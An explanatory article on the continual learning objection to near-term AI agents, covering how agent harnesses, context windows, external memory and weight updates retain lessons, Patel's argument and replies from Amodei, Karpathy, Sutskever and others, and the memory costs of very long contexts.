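# The continual learning objection to near-term autonomous agents

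## What an AI agent keeps from one task to the next

The continual learning objection is an argument about how soon AI agents could take over whole jobs. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it search files, run programs, send messages and look at the results. Agents already do many separate tasks well. The objection is that they don't get better at a job by doing it, as an employee does, because the model stops learning when its developer releases it, and that written notes or very long prompts are a poor substitute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known public version of the argument in June 2025. Agents do keep some information between tasks, which matters for judging the objection, and what they keep depends a good deal on how people set them up.

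### The agent loop

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. What it produces for a given text depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so people in the field call them frozen after release. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) conclude from this in *Learning on the Job* that a deployed agent is usually no more capable on its last day than on its first. They work for a company that sells memory systems for agents, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but the underlying fact about the weights is not in dispute.

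On its own, a model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. The harness adds the request to the end of a longer text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions that apply and the folder the agent is working in, then sends it all to the model. The model produces either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, for example to open the documentation file. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks something,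 the harness also adds the complaint to the end of the text, and the loop starts again.

Codex's requests are stateless, meaning that each one includes the full history the model needs and doesn't rely on a record of earlier requests. An agent can seem to remember what happened ten minutes ago because the current request includes that history.

That text has to fit in the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call, including its own output. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version so that work can continue, a step called compaction.

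### One correction, followed through the system

Suppose a software team's agent writes code that puts customers' names into error messages. The manager types a correction saying that names must stay out of error messages because outside contractors read those messages.

The harness adds the sentence to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model rewrites the code without the names. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context window, with no change to its weights. A colleague who runs the same model in a separate conversation could still get the old mistake. The correction keeps working as long as it stays in the context window, because the harness sends it with every later request.

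The agent may lose the correction that same day. If the session runs long and the harness compacts the conversation, the shorter version can leave the correction out. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that an instruction given only in conversation can disappear at this point. Even if the correction survives compaction, it is lost when the session ends. Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, so the next morning the agent may well put the names back.

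An AI agent can keep a correction from one session to the next if it is stored outside the model. Someone on the team can write the correction into an instruction file, which Claude Code loads at the start of each session and again after compaction. Anthropic suggests doing this when the model makes the same mistake a second time, or when users find themselves typing a correction they typed last session. The model can also write notes for its own later use. Claude Code provides for four kinds of note, one of which is feedback, which covers corrections from the user and approaches the user has approved. The model does not write a note every session, and whether it records a particular correction depends on how useful it predicts the note will be. These notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent on another machine does not receive them, but the team can share the instruction file along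 with the project's code.

In both cases, the agent keeps text, which Anthropic describes as context rather than enforced configuration. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow this text strictly, especially if a rule is vague or conflicts with another.

The remaining option is to train the model on the correction, which changes its weights so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake, even without a reminder. Tablan and colleagues note that training requires equipment, can make the model lose other abilities, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety checks with every update. Hardly any organisation would go to that trouble over one remark about error messages. So in ordinary use, the correction lasts beyond the session only if a person or the model writes it down.

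### A notation for what persists

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, has a compact way to write all this:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ (theta) is the model's weights. The stored state s is whatever the system holds outside the weights, such as notes, instruction files and reusable procedures. The experience e is the record of what the agent did and what came back, including any feedback. U is the update procedure, which takes the old weights, the old state and the new experience and returns a new pair. It might be a training run, or it might be a step in which the model writes a note and the harness saves it. For an agent with frozen weights the rule becomes

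U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

where s′ is the new stored state. The experience leaves its mark on s and none on θ.

The agent's behaviour can still change while its weights θ and the harness's program stay fixed, because its next action also depends on the state s. In the paper's notation, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the weights and program together determine it. The manager's sentence changes s slightly, which makes one sort of code much less likely.

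In the paper's step-by-step model of an agent, s includes both the current context and the files that outlast it. For the dispute over continual learning, it helps to separate the two, with c for the context and m for the files, or external memory. Experience can then persist in three ways.

| Route | What changes | The manager's correction | What ends its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | c | A sentence in the conversation | Compaction may drop it; the end of the session does |
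| External memory | m | A line in a file, which the harness or the model brings back into c | Someone deletes it, or nothing brings it back when it matters |
| Weight updates | θ | A lower chance of writing names into error messages at all | Later training may overwrite it |

A note in external memory (m) does not influence the model until it is back in the context (c). External memory therefore preserves a lesson, but the model must still apply it through in-context learning, as it does in a long conversation. If a model is poor at acting on a certain kind of lesson even when that lesson is in context, organizing the notes better will not help. Weight updates do not depend on in-context learning in this way, which is one reason both sides of the dispute care so much about whether such updates are practical.

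In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) divide an agent in nearly the same way. In their scheme, working memory corresponds to c, long-term memory to m and the core model to θ. They want all three to change, the memories with each interaction and the core model through rare, careful updates that distil the contents of long-term memory.

### How the field came to count notes as learning

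For decades most research on continual learning concerned θ, and its central problem was forgetting. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, in either order, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the corresponding sums with two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The network held both sets of sums in the same weights, so learning one overwrote the other. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. In the 1990s researchers also began trying to use old knowledge to make new tasks easier, which they called lifelong learning. *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning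 The First?* (Thrun, 1995) found that in object recognition, learners that transferred knowledge from earlier tasks generalised more accurately from less data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that a model could also adapt to a task through c. OpenAI's GPT-3 was given typically 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens. On some tasks it came close to models trained specifically for them, with no update to its weights. The paper left open whether such a model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one that it met in training. From 2023 agent developers began to save lessons and procedures outside the model and feed them into later contexts.

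The definition of continual learning has changed along with the methods. *Continual Learning Exam* gives one definition for neural networks in the classical setting, where θ has to adapt to a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones, and another for agents built on language models, where the update may change s, θ or both. In the broad sense, continual learning is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without loss of earlier abilities, by whatever mechanism. An agent with frozen weights automatically fails the classical definition, but it can meet the broad one if what it stores improves its later work without harming its earlier abilities. The broad sense suits the dispute better, because an employer who wants an agent to stop repeating a mistake has no reason to care which part of the system changes.

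Tablan and colleagues show that an agent can learn from earlier attempts while its model's weights stay fixed. They gave agents 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The agents had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the model wrote a lesson into an external memory that it could search on later attempts. When the only feedback was whether the attempt had succeeded, the open-weights model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times its success rate without memory, and after solving a task it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time. When the feedback after a failure also included the correct sequence of actions, its success rate was 2.6 times the rate without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. With the same kind of correction, the success rate of a stronger model,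 Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Each round used the same 97 tasks, though. An agent that had received the correct actions for a task had in effect already seen the answer, so the larger gains are evidence of retention and reuse more than of growing skill at the bank's work in general. The smaller gain, from the verdict alone, is more interesting because the agent had to work out its own lesson. Both meet the broad definition, but so would an agent that kept a single useful note, so a serious objection has to be about how much an agent improves, how quickly, and on what kinds of work. Dorovatas and colleagues expect a frozen core model to limit improvement, though they argue from the design and not from experimental results. They argue that a store of experiences either grows without bound or has to be compressed, which may lose something important, and that the core model cannot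 adapt to a fundamental change in the kind of material it meets.

### Learning on the job

The objection is about on-the-job learning, which is continual learning during deployment, from the work itself and the feedback it brings. Continual learning is a broader term that also covers training before deployment, as when a developer trains a model on law and then on medicine without the model forgetting what it learned about law.

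Liu's *Learning on the Job* (2020), which predates the banking study of the same title by six years, sets stricter requirements. The agent must discover by itself that there is something new to learn, gather its own training data, and learn the new task without interrupting its work. His example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When a stranger arrives, the robot should recognize that the face is new, ask for a name, take some pictures, and greet the guest by name the next time. Liu considered gathering the data the hardest and least studied of the three steps.

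By that standard, the manager's correction is an easy case, because the manager spotted the mistake, knew the right answer and put it into a sentence. People learn much of a job without such explicit feedback, for example when nobody reads their report or a client stops calling. Liu estimates that people acquire about 70% of human knowledge while working. Liu names no study for the figure, but the objection does not depend on the exact number.

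A new employee learns from both kinds of feedback over her first six months, and she remembers each day's work the next morning. She infers from a remark about error messages that the company worries about privacy, and applies this to spreadsheets that nobody mentioned. She also learns whom to ask and which checks people actually rely on, mostly without anyone deciding to record these things in a file.

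## The objection as Dwarkesh Patel and others put it

Patel came to his view by trying to use language models in his own work. In his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), published on 2 June, he estimates that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his production work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He wanted the models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting, and sometimes write an essay with him, passage by passage. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks.

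These are short, self-contained jobs with text going in and text coming out, so language models should be at their best. Patel was impressed by the 5 out of 10, but it bothered him that the score stayed there. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience responds to and working out what excites him. He could keep changing a model's standing instructions, but in his experience this didn't come close to producing the improvement he saw in employees. So he kept paying a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

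This is one customer's judgement of the models of early 2025. He didn't compare them with a new human editor given the same written instructions and no chance to practise. Still, the example shows the kind of failure he means. A test of separate tasks would miss it, because a new editor might also earn a 5 on the first day.

### Saxophone lessons and lost reasons

Patel explains the difference with a music lesson. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. The instructions may get better with every pupil, but nobody learns to play. Patel thinks users who keep refining their prompts are like this teacher.

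The analogy works well for skills that depend on breath and fingers, where written description helps least. But a model that edits transcripts is more like an accomplished player joining a new band than a beginner. Such a player has to learn how the band likes to end its songs, and written notes can help a good deal with that. Patel partly allows for this, since he expects text summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, which he describes as very text-based.

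He also concedes that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its early suggestions are bad. About four paragraphs in, he rewrites a whole paragraph himself to show the model what he wants, and its suggestions for the next paragraph can then be good. He complains that the model loses this understanding of his style when the session ends.

In this case, though, the model picked up his style from a rewritten paragraph, which he could save and show to the model again the next day, even if he couldn't say what makes it good. A summary such as "prefers short, concrete sentences" would lose most of what the example contains. His doubts therefore apply more to descriptions of what a model has learned than to saved examples.

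Patel's coding example involves another kind of loss. After he used the command that compacts the conversation, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it. A programmer can usually write such a reason in one line beside the code, so the example shows a problem with careless compaction but gives little evidence about knowledge that nobody can put into words.

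### The argument in numbered premises

Patel does not number his steps. Set out in order, they come to this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A deployed model does not improve in this way. Its weights are frozen, and what it picks up in a session disappears when the session ends.
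3. Prompts, notes and summaries cannot make up for this, because much of what a worker learns is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words.
4. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions likelier when they lead to higher reward, cannot make up for it either. It needs a purpose-built environment for each skill, and a job contains too many small skills.
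5. Nobody will find another way to give models this kind of learning within the next few years.

The conclusion is that agents will not be able to work as employees within a few years, although they will automate many separate tasks.

In premise 4, an RL environment is a practice task with some way of scoring the result. Patel argued that his editors became good without anyone building such environments for the parts of their work. As a way around this, he considered that a smarter model might turn a user's general feedback into practice problems with checkable answers and train itself on them. He thought this sounded "really hard", and he did not know how well it would carry over to different kinds of task and feedback.

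Premise 5 has the least support. Patel based it on seeing no obvious way to fit continuous learning into the current kind of model, and he acknowledges that he is not an AI researcher. He didn't think the problem would last forever, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as well as a person does.

### What the laboratories are paying for

Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on what the AI labs are doing. A supply chain of companies now builds RL environments for them, to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, which Patel calls "pre-baking". People don't have to practise every piece of software they might use before they start work. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job too, pre-baking is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

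He makes a similar point about robots. A person can learn to operate today's robot hardware by remote control with very little training, so he thinks the hardware is mostly good enough and robots lack a good enough learning algorithm. Without a better one, developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

The spending is weak evidence about what the laboratories expect. A company that thought a human-like learner was three years away would still want to sell a model that can handle spreadsheets this year, and a company that was unsure would probably pay for both. One commenter on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought that OpenAI's hiring of Wall Street staff to produce training data might only mean that it wanted a specialised product for rich customers. Another suggested that practice in enough different environments could teach a model how to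 learn, and proposed testing whether models trained on more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once deployed, with no further training. If they do, the spending is helping to produce a human-like learner and doesn't suggest that one is far off.

Patel also replies to the objection that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He describes a dinner conversation in which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel agrees that training would work, but thinks it would not be worth building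 a pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task.

This is an argument about cost. If a training pipeline costs K to build and saves v each time someone uses the skill, it pays for itself only when the number of uses n is large enough that

n × v > K

For one laboratory's slides, n is small. Premise 4 could become false if agents learned to build and run such pipelines themselves. K would then fall, and by the same inequality, many skills that are too local to train for today would become worth training for.

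### How much learning is enough

Premise 1 is about people, and the conclusion is about agents. Even if people are valuable mainly because they learn, an agent might do the same job with less learning and a better start. Write an agent's performance after a time t at work as

p(t) = p₀ + g(t)

where p₀ is its performance on the first day and g(t) is what it has gained since. An employer has some standard B in mind. A new employee often starts well below B and reaches it through a large g. An agent with a higher p₀ needs less. Patel grants that at many tasks a model may start above the average person, so it is not enough for him to show that an agent's g is smaller than a person's. He has to show that it is too small to reach B.

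The macrophage example supports Patel's objection. Some of what the biologist knows exists only in her laboratory, so no developer could have put it into p₀, however good the model. Almost any job will therefore require an agent to learn some things after it starts work, though it need not learn them the way a human does. Much of a company's local knowledge is in documents and messages, and Patel himself points out that an AI worker could read all of them in minutes. The agent would still have to learn whatever nobody wrote down, which probably matters more for a video editor than for someone who prepares tax returns.

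Patel moves between two standards. In June he wrote that agents would not be able to "operate as actual employees at your firm". But the ability he put a date on was much more demanding, because it meant learning any white-collar job as easily, organically, seamlessly and quickly as a human. An agent could fall well short of that and still replace people in many jobs. He also expected laboratories to release "a broken early version of continual learning" long before anything human-like. The argument is most defensible if its premises are about enough learning for a particular job. But premise 5 then has to exclude the broken early version too, and Patel gives no reason to think that version would be useless.

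### What Karpathy and Sutskever added

Two well-known researchers supported parts of this in interviews with Patel in late 2025, though their claims differ from his.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* to think of an agent almost as an employee or an intern. People do not give Claude or Codex the work they would give an employee, he said, because the agents "just don't work". They lacked continual learning, but they were also not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input and were poor at using a computer. He expected solving all these problems to take about a decade, an intuition he drew from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field. His figure is therefore not an estimate for continual learning alone.

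Karpathy was closer to Patel on what a solution might need. Patel asked whether continual learning could emerge by itself if developers trained models with rewards that spanned many sessions, and Karpathy was doubtful. He compared a person's waking day to a context window that fills up, and sleep to a process that distils some of the day's experience into the brain's weights, which models lack. He suggested that a model might have to review what happened, generate practice data from it and train a small set of weights for each user.

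He also gave a reason to doubt that RL resembles an employee's practice, which supports premise 4. In RL on a mathematics problem, a model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts, and training reinforces every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including any wrong turns. A person who solves the problem thinks about which parts went well. Karpathy believes that people use RL mostly for motor skills and hardly at all for problem-solving. If so, learning the saxophone is a poor model for learning to edit, since people learn the two in different ways.

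One of Karpathy's examples complicates Patel's concession about learning within a session. While writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, Karpathy wrote his own routine for coordinating eight processors. Coding models kept urging him to use the standard component instead, which he blamed on their memory of how people usually write such code. Having the local facts in its context did not guarantee that a model would adapt to them, at least as of October 2025.

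Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does very well after 100 hours. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

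Patel suggested that this combines two problems. Models need far more examples than people do, and they are hard to teach without a checkable reward, whereas a junior researcher can pick up a way of thinking from a mentor's conversation and code. Sutskever responded to the second problem by saying that people have a robust value function, an internal sense of whether things are going well before the final result is in. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because she can tell immediately how well she is driving. But he thought a value function would mainly make RL faster, and that poor generalisation was the more basic problem.

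Sutskever agreed with Patel that continual learning is important. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning it when they need it, so he imagines the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Better memory would deal with Patel's complaint about forgetting but not with Sutskever's problem, because a model could keep a perfect record of every day at work and still draw the wrong lessons from it.

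### What Patel kept and changed in 2026

Patel restated his case on 26 June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He moved the saxophone analogy to a footnote, but still did not think a model could build up new skills by passing itself notes. He again argued that an agent has to learn how an organisation fits together, how to work with the people in it and what usually goes wrong, and that a training run shared by all customers cannot cover this.

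But he now gave the opposing view much more consideration. Its supporters say that inefficient training matters little because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They say the model's ability to learn within a session is what matters, and that this is improving. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a future context window could hold six months of work experience.

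Patel's reply is that this would take too much memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the key-value cache. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, he puts this at 320 kilobytes per token. Training packs far more text into far less space. The model has 16 bits per weight and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives

(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) / (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

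The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. This ratio compares storage space and does not measure how much a model learns by either route, but it explains why Patel expects lasting lessons to end up in the weights. He adds that compression helps people generalise, and that remembering every detail would not make someone better at a job.

In 2025 Patel mostly complained that models do not keep what they learn. The main change in his 2026 diagnosis is that he ties this to sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves per example. Updating a model's weights takes a lot of data. The programming tool Cursor does update a model from use, but it uses more than 400 million requests a day to teach the model a single thing, which suggested edits users accept. One office produces far less data about its own habits. In a companion essay on the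 Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel remarks that an educated person does not need a hundred different professors to learn a new programming language, while an already trained model does.

He also strengthened premise 4. In 2025 he argued that building an environment for every small skill is a nuisance, and in 2026 he added that for some skills nobody can build a good one. RL works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point, as they can with software. Amazon would block a thousand copies trying the same checkout, although they could use a replica of the website instead. But nobody can rerun an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision mattered, and the result may take years.

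Premise 5 held up less well. In 2025 Patel wrote that he saw no obvious way to add continuous learning, but a year later he thought that many ideas ought to work. He sketches how one might work at the end of 2027. An agent works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs-up. Its developer then trains the base model to make the predictions that the agent made with the whole week in its context, so that the lessons are stored in the weights. He also describes a more speculative method, "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its work and practises in them, much like the self-made practice he had considered so difficult the year before.

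### Which premise each reply denies

Premises 2 to 5 form an argument by elimination. Patel argues that the model itself does not retain what it learns, then rules out text, RL and any new method in turn. An opponent therefore needs to show only that one of these routes works well enough, or that agents can do without them.

| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| A long enough context window is enough | 2: if the session can go on for months, what the model learns in it need not disappear |
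| Written notes and stored skills are enough | 3: text can carry enough of what a worker learns |
| Developers can update weights during deployment | 4: useful training does not need a purpose-built environment for each skill |
| On-the-job learning is not what holds agents back | 1, as applied to agents: other weaknesses matter more, or a strong start makes up for slow learning |
| AI will soon speed up the research itself | 5: a new method could arrive within a few years |

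Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, denied premise 4 in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. He thought people at work learn mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from RL. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded both as matters of degree, and both are improving. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just had not made this easy to use. He also denied that premise 1 holds for most useful agent work, which he thought was usually limited by something other than learning.

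Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, accepted most of the essay and denied premise 5. He argued that once AI is better than people at programming, research will speed up so much that an advance that seems years away could come within months. He expected a clumsy version of continual learning first, in which developers fine-tune the model every week and later every day, partly on data from real work.

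Patel rejected that line of thought in December 2025, calling it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. By November 2026 he had changed his mind. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated AI research to lead to superintelligence by 2030, largely because of how fast AI has advanced in mathematics, where people can check the results. He thinks much of AI research can be checked in the same way, so a system could speed it up while still being bad at most jobs. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

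## Whether a long enough context window is enough

One reply to Patel is simply to let the session go on, in a context window long enough to hold months of work.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. It also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei argued for context at more length in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

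### The video editor

Patel asked when a model will be able to learn on the job the skill that one of his video editors has after six months.

Amodei answered that the model would not need the six months. Given control of a computer, it would look through the earlier interviews, the edit history and what people had written about the show online, ask Patel and his staff questions, and then do the job. He thought the main obstacle was that models did not yet use computers reliably enough. Patel replied that this would not solve his old problem. He said models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips, but he still could not help them improve.

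Amodei regards in-context learning as real learning, similar to what people do on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, because a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He granted that training takes far more text than any person ever reads, but he thinks a trained model adapts very well to what is in its context.

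Amodei's best example is programming. He said users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory that most jobs lack. Amodei answered that this supports his point, because if a model can read the codebase and then know what an engineer needs six months to learn, it has done in context what the engineer does on the job.

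A long enough context window is a good answer to the objection for any job that leaves a full written record. A video editor's job leaves a partial record. The raw footage and finished cuts are examples of what Patel wants, much like the paragraph he rewrote for a model to imitate, but the record probably contains less about why he rejected a cut.

To get from days of learning to months, the window has to grow. Amodei said that nothing prevents longer contexts from working, and that developers have to train models on them and then serve them. He called this a problem of engineering and inference (running a trained model for its users) rather than research. Patel pointed out that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly that range since, and that people found models got worse when contexts grew much longer. Amodei suggested that this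 happens when a developer trains a model at one length and serves it at a greater one. Patel also wondered whether longer training examples would mean fewer of them for the same computing budget, but they did not pursue the question.

Amodei said that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough". He gave roughly even odds that a model would match the six-month editor within one to three years, and added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

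### Fifteen million tokens

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and computing hardware, had already put a number on the idea in 2025, in response to an earlier suggestion by Amodei:

30,000 tokens a day × 500 days = 15,000,000 tokens

Five hundred working days is about two years, which Nesov considers more than enough time to learn a new job. At about 1.33 tokens per English word, 30,000 tokens is about 22,500 words, which a person could plausibly read, write and say in a day.

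Nesov adds that the model would not need to recall all this word for word. People who read a book a year ago may still have the skills they learned from it even if they can't recite it, and he thinks that kind of memory would be enough for a job. He expects reinforcement learning to teach models to use such long contexts.

But 30,000 tokens is not much for an agent. A programming agent that opens a few large files and runs some tests can use that many on a single task. Nesov was thinking partly of the model's own observations about its work, so his figure suits detailed notes better than a complete log, and someone or something has to decide what the notes include.

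He also concedes that the work has to be mostly text. Patel's editors work with pictures and sound. Suppose that one video frame takes 1,000 tokens. A three-hour interview, sampled at one frame per second, then comes to

3 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 10.8 million tokens

which is most of Nesov's two years. A transcript of the same interview would take perhaps 40,000. An agent could keep the transcript and a list of cuts, and look at frames only when it needs them. Developers are also finding ways to make images smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes merging each three-by-three block of visual features into one, so that an image takes a ninth as many tokens. Still, a good editor's sense of timing depends on the very material that a transcript leaves out. Patel's doubt about work that is not text is therefore a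 strong one for video and a weak one for tax returns.

### What length costs

Almost all language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. In symbols, the output for token t is

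y_t = Σ_j w_tj v_j, with w_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and both sums run over all tokens up to t.

Token t therefore needs t comparisons, and a text of n tokens needs

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 ≈ n²/2

Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons the model makes between tokens. A million tokens require about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, and 15 million require about 1.1 × 10¹⁴, or 225 times as many. The model repeats these comparisons in every layer, usually many times per layer.

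An agent could do this computation gradually as it works, because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change. The system can store them in the key-value cache and compare only the new tokens with them. On day 500, Nesov's worker adds 30,000 tokens and compares each with up to 15 million keys, for a total of 4.5 × 10¹¹ comparisons. That is about a thousand times as many as on the first day, but slightly fewer than for reading one new document of a million tokens. The system has to process the whole history again only if it loses the cache or the developer replaces the model, because a new model cannot use the old one's keys and values. That could well happen several times over two years.

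Storage grows in proportion to length. For the standard design,

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 is for keys and values, and a head is one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side in a layer. A common configuration has 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each at 2 bytes per number, or 4,096 bytes per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 such layers, which gives the 320 kilobytes per token in Patel's argument of June 2026. Fifteen million tokens would then need about 4.9 terabytes. Nesov notes that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so a single digital worker would occupy a third of it. On these figures Patel was right to think that six months of context would take too much memory.

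Newer models need far less memory for long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two methods of saving memory by merging the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. In the first, each new token reads only the merged entries that match it best. The second merges many more tokens into each entry, and each new token reads all the merged entries. With both methods, the cache for a million tokens is about 2% of its size in the common configuration.

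The later V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further. Each entry in its main cache has 512 numbers at half a byte each, plus a one-byte scale for every 16 numbers, for a total of 288 bytes. Many of its 40 layers reuse entries that an earlier layer computed. Across the whole model, the cache grows by 890 bytes per token of context, compared with about 164,000 for 40 layers of the common configuration.

| Model | Bytes per token | 1 million tokens | 15 million tokens |
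|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 389,000 | 389 GB | 5.8 TB |
| Llama 3 70B | about 328,000 | 328 GB | 4.9 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.89 GB | 13.4 GB |

V4.1-Flash accepts at most a million tokens, so the last figure shows only how much storage 15 million would need. It doesn't measure how well the model would use them. Still, 13.4 gigabytes fits on an ordinary memory stick. Computation also grows slowly, with the work of producing one more token rising by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. Some layers still score every stored entry, so a smaller quadratic term remains.

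This changes Patel's comparison of storage per token in the cache and in the weights, which gave a ratio of about 35 million for Llama 3. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, excluding a separate lookup memory, and trained on 45 trillion tokens. At Patel's 16 bits per weight, the weights hold about 0.2 bits per token of training text, compared with 7,120 bits per token in the cache, so the ratio falls to roughly 36,000. That is still a large gap, but storage is now a poor reason to rule out keeping months of text in context, which supports Amodei's description of the problem as engineering on this point.

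### Windows on offer in late 2026

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists the context windows of some current models. Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 take 200,000 tokens, while Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3 Coder Next take about 256,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2 take a million, and GPT-5.6 Sol takes 1.05 million. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, so it would fit only in the last three.

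At Nesov's rate, a million tokens cover 33 working days, so the largest of these windows could already hold a new employee's first six or seven weeks, provided the work is text. His figure of 15 million tokens is still about 14 times the size of that window. Maximum window size has not grown recently, since Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro already took roughly two million tokens.

One reason may be that long contexts remain expensive to serve on most models. Belcak and colleagues measured how many tokens several open-weight models could produce on rented processors, and used this to calculate the cost per token. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers rarely notice, because they usually pay a fixed price per token. Belcak and colleagues argue for keeping contexts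 short, since frequent compaction reduced accuracy little or not at all in their tests. Those tests consist of separate tasks, however, so they don't show whether a worker can manage without remembering the past six months.

### Finding a fact in a full window

A window of a million tokens helps only if the model can use what is in it. In the most familiar tests, the model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now do this almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens.

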